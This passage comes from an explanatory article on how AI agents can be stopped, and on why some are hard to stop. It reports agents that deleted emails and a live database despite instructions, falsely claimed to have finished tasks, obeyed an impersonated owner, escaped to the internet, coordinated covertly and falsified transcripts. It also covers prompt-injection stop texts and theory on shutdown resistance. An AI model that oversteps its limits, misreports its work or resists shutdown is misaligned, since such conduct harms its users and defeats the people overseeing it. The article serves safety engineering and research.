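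The match must still be exact, so that a message like "please stop by the chemist's page and check the price" doesn't abort anything. But people in a panic don't check the list of accepted phrases. In September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed neither "stop deleting my emails" nor "wait", though "wait" had worked in February.

A change to the default queue mode may help more. By July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the default was "steer", so a message like "stop deleting my emails" should reach the model before its next step. But a steered message does not interrupt a tool that is already running. Another comment in Yue's screenshot read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that comment introduced a single command that deleted emails in a loop, a steered message would have waited for the loop to finish. According to OpenClaw's *Queue steering*, messages also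 wait during some other operations, including a compaction the user requested.

### A stop request from a stranger

An agent that is easy to stop by message may also stop for the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent had email, a Discord account and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

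In one test, a researcher who was not the agent's owner changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent refused to accept them as the owner in the channel they had already been using. In a new private channel, it accepted them and agreed to their request to shut down, perhaps because it had no earlier conversation there to compare. The paper's summary describes the agent as complying with the shutdown, but a figure caption describes it as only beginning to prepare for one.

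This was a single success in a study designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often such a trick would work. It does show why the model is a poor judge of who is allowed to stop it. Every Discord account has a numeric ID that never changes, even when the display name does. A framework can compare that ID with the owner's before the message reaches the model.

The harm from an unwanted stop depends on the agent's job. If the agent answers a shop's customers, a rival who copies the owner's name could take it offline during a sale. Someone who can pass as the owner can also give other orders, many of them more harmful than a shutdown.

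Shapira and colleagues also found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when it had not. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without checking whether the secret was gone. So an operator who receives the reply "I have stopped" should check whether the program is still running.

The same caution applies to an agent's promises. Windows Central reports that Yue's agent apologized and said it had saved a rule requiring it to get explicit approval in future. OpenClaw adds certain instruction files to the prompt on every turn, so a rule stored in one of them would be more likely to survive compaction than a chat message. But the agent can edit those files, and the rule works only if the model follows it.

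### What a dependable stop requires

The person who notices the problem must be able to reach a control that stops the agent. Yue, who works on AI safety, was the operator and was authorized to end the run, but the control that worked was at the Mac mini. She could have ended the process from her phone if she had set up remote login beforehand. Withdrawing the agent's access to her email account would probably have stopped the deletions too, much as revoking an OpenAI key stopped AutoGPT. These are ordinary precautions, but her home setup lacked them.

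A stop also needs some check on who is using it, and how strict that check should be varies. Perez notes that anyone may press an escalator's stop button, even though an unnecessary stop can injure riders. Pausing an email-sorting agent for an hour does little harm, so its owner could reasonably let anyone in the household do it. An agent that handles customer records needs a stricter check, but an operator who has to find a password takes longer to stop it.

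Finally, the stop has to work whatever the model outputs next. Pressing Ctrl-C and revoking a key both meet this requirement. So does an approval step in the framework, which doesn't halt the agent but keeps a harmful command from running. AutoGPT had one in 2023, and other products do now. GitHub says that its Copilot command-line agent, even when working alone, cannot take actions that need permission unless the user has granted it full permissions. Anthropic released a way to control its coding agent from a phone the day after Yue's post, and when Willison tried it, he had to approve every new action. OpenClaw can also ask before running commands not on an approved list.

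With a check like that on deletions, losing Yue's instruction would have mattered much less. The model could still have issued the "nuclear option" command, but the framework would have held it until she answered.

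## What keeps running after the program is killed

Ending an agent's main program stops its loop, so the program sends no more requests to the model. Other programs and services may still be carrying out work it requested earlier. How much continues depends on what the agent started and where.

### A shop agent, killed at two in the afternoon

Suppose the shop owner's agent now manages the stock. It has started two sub-agents, one to compare suppliers and one to place orders. It has scheduled a job that reorders bestsellers at midnight each night and rented a cloud server to resize product photographs. It can also pay suppliers through a payment service. At 2 p.m. the owner sees that the agent is ordering far too many candles and force-quits the main program.

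The sub-agent that places orders may survive. If it runs inside the main program, it ends when that program does. But if it is a separate program that the main one launched (a child process), force-quitting the main program on a Mac or Linux machine normally leaves the child running, and the operating system assigns it a new parent. Ctrl-C is often more thorough because the terminal sends the interrupt to the whole group of programs running in the foreground, but a child launched in the background can fall outside that group. If the sub-agent places a $40 order every three minutes and the owner finds it at half past three, 90 minutes after killing the main program, it will have placed 30 more orders, worth $1,200.

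The main program may also restart. Operating systems have a service manager that starts background programs and can restart them if they exit unexpectedly, and it may treat a forced kill as a crash. The owner has to use the service manager to stop the agent and to keep it from starting again at the next reboot. Otherwise the agent may reload its saved memory and continue its task.

The scheduled job still runs at midnight. The scheduler belongs to the operating system or a cloud service, and it doesn't check whether the program that created the job still exists. The job may not involve a model. It could be a short script that orders 200 candles whenever stock falls below 500. The rented server also keeps running and incurring charges until someone shuts it down. If the agent installed a copy of itself there, that copy has its own loop and keys.

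Logins also outlast the program. When the agent signed in to a supplier's website, the site issued a session token, which works like a temporary pass. A surviving sub-agent, or a thief with a copy of the token, can still use it after the program is killed. Changing the password ends existing sessions on some services but not others.

Work the agent has handed to someone else may also continue. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, completed or can still be stopped. It also warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

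Counting everything the agent started, the time to halt in this example is at least ten hours, though the force-quit took a second.

### Where a halt can act

People can interrupt an agent's activity at several points, and each leaves something out.

| Point of halt | What it stops | What it misses | Who controls it | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host (the operating system or virtual machine) | The agent's program, and its child processes if the administrator ends them too | Cloud servers, copies elsewhere, instructions already sent | Whoever administers the machine | Half-finished work, and other programs if the whole virtual machine goes down |
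| Framework | The loop, queued messages, tool requests that have not yet run | Programs running outside the framework; fails if the framework freezes | The operator | Little, if it targets one agent |
| Credentials | New use of a particular account or service | Local activity, other accounts, some tokens that have not expired | The account's owner or the service | Any other software that shares the key |
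| Network | Traffic between the agent and the outside | Actions on the machine itself, work already handed over | The network administrator or cloud company | Other programs on the same connection, perhaps including the operator's remote login |
| Model provider | New replies from that provider's model | Scripts, scheduled jobs, agents that switch to another model | The provider | Legitimate users, if the provider can't single out the agent |
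| Hardware | All computation on the machines that lose power | Machines elsewhere | The machines' owner or the data centre | Every other job on those machines |

Stopping the service on the host ends the main program, but the shop owner also has to find the sub-agent, delete the midnight job, shut down the cloud server, and revoke the supplier and payment credentials.

A credential can keep working after it is revoked. Some services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. Unless such a service also keeps a list of cancelled tokens, a token revoked an hour before it expires will work for that hour. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". He and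 Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, also recommend giving each agent its own identity. If the shop's agent and its online checkout share one payment key, revoking the key to stop the agent also stops the checkout from taking payments.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. According to Gulf News, this may mean restricting network access and interrupting the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models,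 as well as stopping the agents' own processes.

Cutting the model link would not stop the midnight script, but the main program, both sub-agents and any copy on the cloud server would stop receiving replies, provided they use the same provider and have no other model to fall back on.

The NCSC also wants every agent to run in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources it can reach. DIGIT reports that for particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers the most robust approach to be an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. An agent confined this way can't rent a server, so less keeps running after it is killed. But it also can't pay suppliers, which is the job most businesses have the agent for.

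Under the same advice, an operator whose agent communicates with other organizations' systems should make it as easy as possible for those organizations to see where the activity comes from. Hugging Face could defend itself in July, but it couldn't tell OpenAI to stop its agents because it lacked that information.

### What the commercial kill switches do

Security companies now sell tools for stopping AI agents. CrowdStrike, an American company whose software monitors business computers for attacks, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike (2026) says an authorized administrator can terminate an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network. The software logs each action.

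At launch, though, termination worked only at CrowdStrike's AI Gateway, a central point through which a customer routes its AI traffic. Termination on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, was to come "soon". CrowdStrike argues that rival tools that only watch the network can't stop an action on the computer, and can't detect anything when an agent uses a locally installed model. Its own termination feature seems to have much the same gap until the endpoint version arrives. The block on relaunching may narrow that gap, but the announcement gives no test results for any of these features.

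Several competitors offer something similar, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Straiker's product suspends individual agents or revokes their access to tools and data. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. This is faster than waiting for a person to decide, but it will also halt some agents that were doing nothing wrong. A person or program still has to identify the right agent, which Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, considers harder than stopping it.

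### Halting a stranger's agent with text

When someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner has no access to the agent's host, framework or credentials. The owner can block the agent's connection if they can tell it from a customer's. They also control the text on the site, which the agent reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested whether that text could make an agent stop, using prompt injection as a defence.

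Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts that ask agents to do harmful tasks on copies of websites, such as collecting people's contact details or spreading misinformation. The agents used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, and a Qwen model stripped of its safety training. In every run, the researchers placed a stop text on the second page the agent visited. They excluded runs in which the model had already refused the task by itself. They counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before doing anything harmful.

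The researchers compared several kinds of text. An automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude its task was illegitimate produced wording that stopped 47% of runs on average. A handwritten command to stop worked in 46% of runs, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws in 23%, and a string of characters optimized against one small model in 4%.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. The automated wording stopped 98% of runs in one setup where a Grok-4.3 agent could also see images of the pages. Averaged over all the texts, the stop rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. Attackers can also prepare for the defence. When the operator instructed a Grok-4.3 agent to ignore stop requests on web pages, the automated wording halted 31% of all runs, down from 71%.

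The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 agents completed 79% of ordinary tasks on clean pages, 22% on pages with the automated wording, and less than 1% on pages with the handwritten command. A shop that put such text on every page would block its own customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest using it only where harm is concentrated, such as on account settings and payment pages.

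The success rates are probably higher than a website owner would get, because the researchers made sure the text reached every agent. A real agent might skip the page or drop the text from its prompt. The researchers also ran each combination only once, tested only agents that use websites, and did not measure whether the agents that kept going caused harm. A method that works about half the time may still be useful to someone with no access to the agent's machine, but it would be a poor choice for the operator, who can end the process.

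### When an abrupt halt does harm

Engineers who design industrial machines have long had to decide how suddenly to stop them. The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards. For an emergency stop, the standard permits category 0 or 1, depending on the machine. For example, a heavy saw blade may keep spinning after the power is cut. A motor can brake the blade to a halt sooner, but it needs power.

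Force-quitting an agent resembles a category 0 stop. Suppose the shop's agent sends a supplier $900 and the owner kills it before it marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and pays another $900. Programmers guard against this by attaching a unique reference to each payment, so the payment service detects a repeated request and does not pay twice.

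Similar precautions protect data. An agent moving customer records between two databases can copy each record, check the copy, and only then delete the original. Killing it midway leaves some duplicates but loses no records. Within one database, a programmer can group several changes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or discards. Transactions rarely extend across two companies' systems, so a payment at a bank can still fail to match the entry in the shop's accounts.

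In outline, a controlled stop for an agent would have the framework refuse new tool requests, finish or reverse the current one, record what remains undone, and end the program. The stop needs a time limit in case the program hangs. Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers, signals a program to exit and by default forces it to after ten seconds. That is plenty of time to record a payment but far too little for a long migration, so operators have to set the limit to suit the task.

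The framework should do this winding down itself, because asking the model to tidy up would give a confused or hijacked agent more chances to act. If an agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, even ten seconds may be too long, and the owner should kill it immediately and repair the half-finished work later.

Larger systems may need to stop in a particular order. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and models it on process plants. For example, if the owner of an agent that sends orders to a warehouse shuts down the stock database first, the ordering sub-agent might mistake the missing figures for zero stock and order more candles. Stopping the sub-agent first avoids this.

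### What a halt could not restore at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

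By the time Lemkin learned of the deletion, the command had finished, so halting the agent could not restore the records. The agent told him Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but he tried it anyway and wrote on X that it had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

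Lemkin seems to have got his data back, although the evidence is his own account and the vendor's. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned records he could have restored in minutes. After an incident, the operator should check the backups directly.

Masad also said that Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This protects data better than a faster halt does, because a mistaken deletion then destroys only test data. Backups are a limited remedy because restoring yesterday's copy discards today's legitimate orders.

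### Whether local controls are enough

Many security practitioners think organizations can handle this with methods they already have. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and use familiar defences, such as attack detection, to keep other people's agents out. He thinks those defences still work, though attacks will come faster. Trzupek would first inventory every agent, then divide them into small groups that administrators can manage through existing cloud controls. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) also favours containment.

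Most of these people sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. But the Hugging Face intrusion somewhat supports their view, since the company's own defences stopped it.

Some people who worry about dangerous AI think it is better compared to other things people struggle to shut down than to a program on a laptop. A flash flood arrives too fast for anyone to react, and a plot for a coup goes unnoticed until it is too late. Closing a large bank would hurt everyone who depends on it. Armies defend themselves, and invasive weeds spread faster than people can pull them up. The internet has no single part whose failure would bring it all down. Any one of these properties, if strong enough, can make a system very hard to shut down.

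The comparison with the internet fits today's agents best. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, so they build services that keep working when some of the machines lose power. The shop's agent has a service manager that restarts it, a cloud server that works independently, and perhaps a second model to use when the first is unavailable. These are all ordinary good practice, but anyone trying to stop the agent has to find and turn off each of them. Software is also easy to copy, and people make copies for their own convenience long before any agent does so unprompted.

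Still, the rest of the comparison is weaker for an agent like the shop's. It doesn't spread by itself, and its owner can manage a day without it. Dependence on AI may well grow, and those who make the comparison expect this dependence to cause the most immediate trouble, partly because people become attached to AI systems they treat as friends. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the operator knows everywhere the agent's activity is running. If so, revoking credentials, stopping services and shutting down servers should be enough, though this takes some effort and causes some disruption. A list of known locations doesn't help with a server that the agent rented and nobody recorded, or with a copy that belongs to somebody else.

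An organization can find out in advance whether it knows about everything it would need to shut down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organization tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. An agent should get no system access until it has passed.

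The article cites the July incident to explain why the drill has to cover agents working together. According to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time could have missed this coordination.

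For the shop, a drill might take an evening. The owner would set up the agent with a test payment account and a supplier's practice site, let it start its usual sub-agents and jobs, and order it to stop. Then the owner would look for surviving processes, try each of the agent's credentials, and check the cloud bill for servers still running. The drill should last past midnight, because the scheduled job shows no activity until then.

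## Whether an agent has reason to resist being stopped

The midnight job in the shop example outlasts the halt by accident. An agent might also obstruct a halt because that helps with its task. Researchers have argued for nearly two decades about when this would happen, mostly using mathematical models of agents that rank outcomes and choose accordingly. In these models, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it chooses the actions that lead to it, whether or not it has feelings.

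### Why staying in operation helps with most goals

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the basic argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so disabling the switch helps it succeed. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi has the same reason to disable its switch, even without an instinct for survival. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would find the same means useful.

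Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a stocktake if nobody interferes, and the owner has a 20% chance of stopping it first. Its chance of success is then 72%. Disabling the off switch raises this to 90%, so an agent whose only goal is a completed stocktake will disable it unless the attempt lowers that chance by more than 18 percentage points.

The example assumes that the agent foresees the stop and can prevent it. It also assumes that the stop would make a completed stocktake less likely, which would not be true if the owner planned to finish the count by hand. Finally, it assumes that the agent has no other goal that outweighs the gain from disabling the switch.

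An agent may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes. Carrying on after a request to stop would then serve one goal and frustrate another. The outcome depends on how much weight each goal has, and the general argument doesn't specify this. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has justified assuming that agents lack such other goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a reason in 2023 to expect that a trained agent's goals will favour staying on. Many different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different actions in a new situation. Suppose that in a new situation one action shuts the agent down and nine let it continue. If the agent's learned goals are equally likely to favour any of the ten, it shuts down only one time in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all ten are equally likely, because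 training carries over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Thorstad also points to philosophers who doubt that AI systems maximize goals. That doubt is reasonable for agents built on language models, since the agent's goal is a line of text in a prompt, alongside other instructions. But the basic argument doesn't require a perfect maximizer, because an agent that is good at removing obstacles to a task could treat an off switch as one.

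### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what its operator wants has a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know how much the human values a particular action. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

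Suppose the shop's agent is considering a large order of candles. The order's value to the owner, U, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the owner knows which value is correct. If the agent orders at once, the expected value is E[U] = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, the owner allows a good order and stops a bad one, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

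An agent never does worse by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly. The human's decision reveals whether the action is good, and free information can't make a rational agent worse off. The human stops the agent only when going ahead would have been bad by the agent's own standard, so the agent loses nothing by being stopped.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner errs in either direction with probability e, stopping a good order or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. The agent should then defer only while e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so it would defer even to a fairly careless owner. A more confident agent would be less tolerant of mistakes:

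| Probability that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Agent should defer while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

An agent that is certain of what its owner wants expects to gain nothing by letting the owner decide whether to stop it, and expects to lose if the owner sometimes decides wrongly. This is dangerous when the agent is mistaken, because it still has the same reason to bypass the off switch.

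An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be fairly sure what it is supposed to do, the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

They also derive an exact expression for the case where the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

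Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the stops were random. If the human's decisions don't depend on the action's value, the slope is zero and only the second term remains.

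An agent that can't tell who sent a stop message is in a similar position, because some stop messages may come from people who don't have its operator's interests in mind. Checking the sender's identity before the message reaches the model lowers e, which gives the agent more reason to comply.

Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent produces less value when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

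The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players with private information. If the shop's agent knows that a supplier is about to close and can't explain this to the owner, it will expect the owner to stop some good orders, even if the owner reasons sensibly.

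### How interruptions can distort learning

An agent that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions without any concept of an off switch. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and revises its estimates of how much reward each action leads to. If people often interrupt it in one place, the lost reward can lower its estimates for actions that lead there. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that avoid this. Roughly, a safely interruptible agent learns the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it during training.

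Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by a short aisle or a long one. A delivery is worth 10 by the short aisle and 7 by the long one. A worker overrides the robot on half of its trips down the short aisle and sends it back, and those trips are worth 0.

Two standard learning methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, lead to different behavior here. Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action the robot actually takes, even if the worker forced it. Its estimate for the short aisle settles around 5, so the robot switches to the long aisle and in effect learns to avoid the worker. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action available, whatever the robot then does. In the short aisle the best next action is still to deliver, so the estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using that aisle.

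In symbols, Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′) for the action taken. Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. (The example sets r to 0 and γ to 1.)

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change. The changed version updates its estimates with the action the robot would have chosen by itself, instead of the action it was forced to take. There are limits on how often people can interrupt, because a robot that always has to turn back never learns what a delivery is worth.

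"Safely Interruptible Agents", which newspapers called Google's "big red button", studies what agents learn from interruptions and takes for granted that the program can be stopped. For language-model agents, the result matters mainly during training. An owner who presses Ctrl-C doesn't change the model's parameters. But if the training software scores interrupted runs as failures, training could favour whatever makes an interruption less likely.

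### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what preferences would lead an agent to leave its off switch alone. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job competently. His first theorem shows that these requirements conflict under six conditions, which Thorstad sets out:

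- The agent ranks two options the same way whatever other options it has.
- Its rankings are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Shifting probability between results it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It is indifferent to interfering with the button, apart from what the interference leads to.

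Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a button press will try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause one. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, and someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 7. If the agent can cut the probability to 0.1 by interfering, the expected value rises to 9.4, so it interferes. If the two values are swapped, the agent has an incentive to press the button itself.

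Thornley also shows that patience strengthens the incentive to manipulate the button, because a patient agent loses more of the future it values when it is shut down. If an agent gains 1 unit of value a day and values each day at 90% of the one before, running forever is worth 10 units to it. At 99%, running forever is worth 100 units, so the agent would give up ten times as much to avoid the same risk of permanent shutdown.

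Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor ranks them as equal. It should have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. If the agent can spend the hour before a shutdown in two ways, it picks the better one, but it has no preference between a one-hour run and a five-hour run. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would start to prefer the five-hour run if someone added a small bonus to it. Thornley's agent would not, so the prospect of getting more done gives this agent no reason to delay a shutdown.

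According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. They trained the agents to choose the game's length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what the human wants, as in the off-switch game.

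Thorstad objects that an agent loses a lot by choosing at random. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 100, while one trained to choose randomly between them averages about 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

Thorstad also doubts that we can infer from the theorem how an agent will respond to a request to shut down. In Thornley's setup, nobody has made such a request when the agent decides what to do about the button. A request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, as in the off-switch game. An agent that values doing what people ask would also care about the act of interfering with the button, so it would not meet Thornley's last condition. Thornley argues, though, that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to manipulating the button.

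Thorstad's reply is less reassuring about ordinary runaway agents than about existential catastrophes. He disputes the claim that agents would cause such a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned them not to, but an agent can do a lot of damage without causing one. An agent might also interfere with its button before anyone has made a request, when it has no warning to take into account.

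### An agent that aims to be switched off

Conitzer discusses an unorthodox alternative, also explored by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in which the agent's primary goal is to shut itself down, and it does useful work only if it can't. The operator builds one sandbox inside another and puts a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any agent capable enough to be dangerous can escape it and reach the button. A weaker agent stays inside and does its work. The operator could also set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the agent visits it, in case the agent gains unrestricted access to the web.

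Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous agent under this scheme if four assumptions hold. The builders must anticipate every dangerous ability and make sure a slightly weaker agent could already escape the inner sandbox. They must increase agents' abilities in small enough steps to test one that can escape but is not yet dangerous. That agent must press the button immediately. The builders must then stop making stronger agents.

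Conitzer considers these assumptions strong. Before shutting down, an agent might launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off, and builders might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on. The scheme also does little about a weak agent that runs away. Summer Yue's agent could delete her emails without breaking out of anything, because she had given it access to them.

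### When one part of an agent defeats a halt

The formal models treat the agent as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. In a 2023 comment thread about AutoGPT, one participant argued that the more likely danger was an agent whose many subprocesses each pursued their own subgoal, while no part had a view of the whole.

The commenter imagined an agent whose subprocesses are researching superconductors as one step towards some larger goal. One subprocess monitors the computers they use and finds more when needed. A user tries to shut everything down from the top, and some parts comply. The monitoring subprocess detects only that its computers are about to disappear, so it rents new cloud servers in the usual way and the research continues. No part of the system has an overall goal of surviving. A system can therefore resist a halt even if most of its parts would accept one.

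This case was hypothetical, and the commenter expected such failures mainly in large stacks of subprocesses working on hard problems. But some ordinary software already behaves similarly. A service manager may restart a killed program, and a cloud service may replace a server that somebody shut down on purpose.

Making an agent uncertain about what people want would not help here. In the off-switch game, the robot learns about what the human wants from the human's decision to stop it, whereas the monitoring subprocess detects only that it has fewer computers. A more direct remedy is to send the halt to every part of the agent and have the framework check for it before renting a server or starting a program. The operator could also withhold the credentials for renting servers. Like other halts that don't rely on the model, this works regardless of what the parts prefer.

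### How often current agents resist

In controlled tests, current models usually comply with a request to stop, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports overall non-compliance of 0.8% to 3.6% across three settings.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, placed 21 agents in realistic scenarios that contained no harmful instructions but gave them a motive to misbehave. When the motive was to resist a shutdown or restriction, the agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, in 15.8% of cases. The rate averaged 20.9% across five motives and was 26.0% when the motive was to save effort by taking a shortcut.

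Because the researchers designed these scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, the rates don't show how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use. The comparison between motives is more useful, and it suggests that an agent is more likely to cause trouble by cutting corners than by trying to avoid shutdown. Chen and colleagues think the rate for shutdown is probably lower because safety training has given it attention. If so, the rate may not stay low for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can undo that training.

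## How long it takes to notice a runaway agent

An agent that would stop as soon as it was told to can still run for days if nobody knows that something is wrong. On 8 July 2026, a batch of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. The alert that led the company to stop them came eleven days later, and staff began ending the runs within six hours. Summer Yue struggled to stop her agent, but she noticed the problem quickly because she was reading its messages on her phone as it worked.

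### Why the first signs are easy to miss

A harmful run can consist of steps that each look harmless. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads the emails, saves what it finds to a working file, and emails the result. That email contains customers' raw data as well as the summary, so the agent has leaked the data. Someone approving one action at a time could easily have allowed all four.

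An agent's messages can also mislead its operator. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that refused a malicious request in text, then inspected files or made changes later in the same run. The refusal was only text, and the framework kept the loop running. An operator who read the refusal would reasonably think the agent had stopped.

A reader may see only a fragment of what a large group of agents is doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests and that about 1,200 of them used the unauthorized message board. In a random sample of 30 of those 1,200, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

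Some of the agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its monitors. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator can't fully trust an agent's transcript.

Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the agent's owner. If the shop's agent enters wrong prices, the owner sees the losses in the accounts, but if it floods a stranger's website with requests, the owner may notice nothing unusual until the stranger complains. Before complaining, the stranger has to work out whose agent it is.

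### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes a longer report from the victim. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
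| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated the failure of a service that agents had taken over | OpenAI's responders, who took the service offline |
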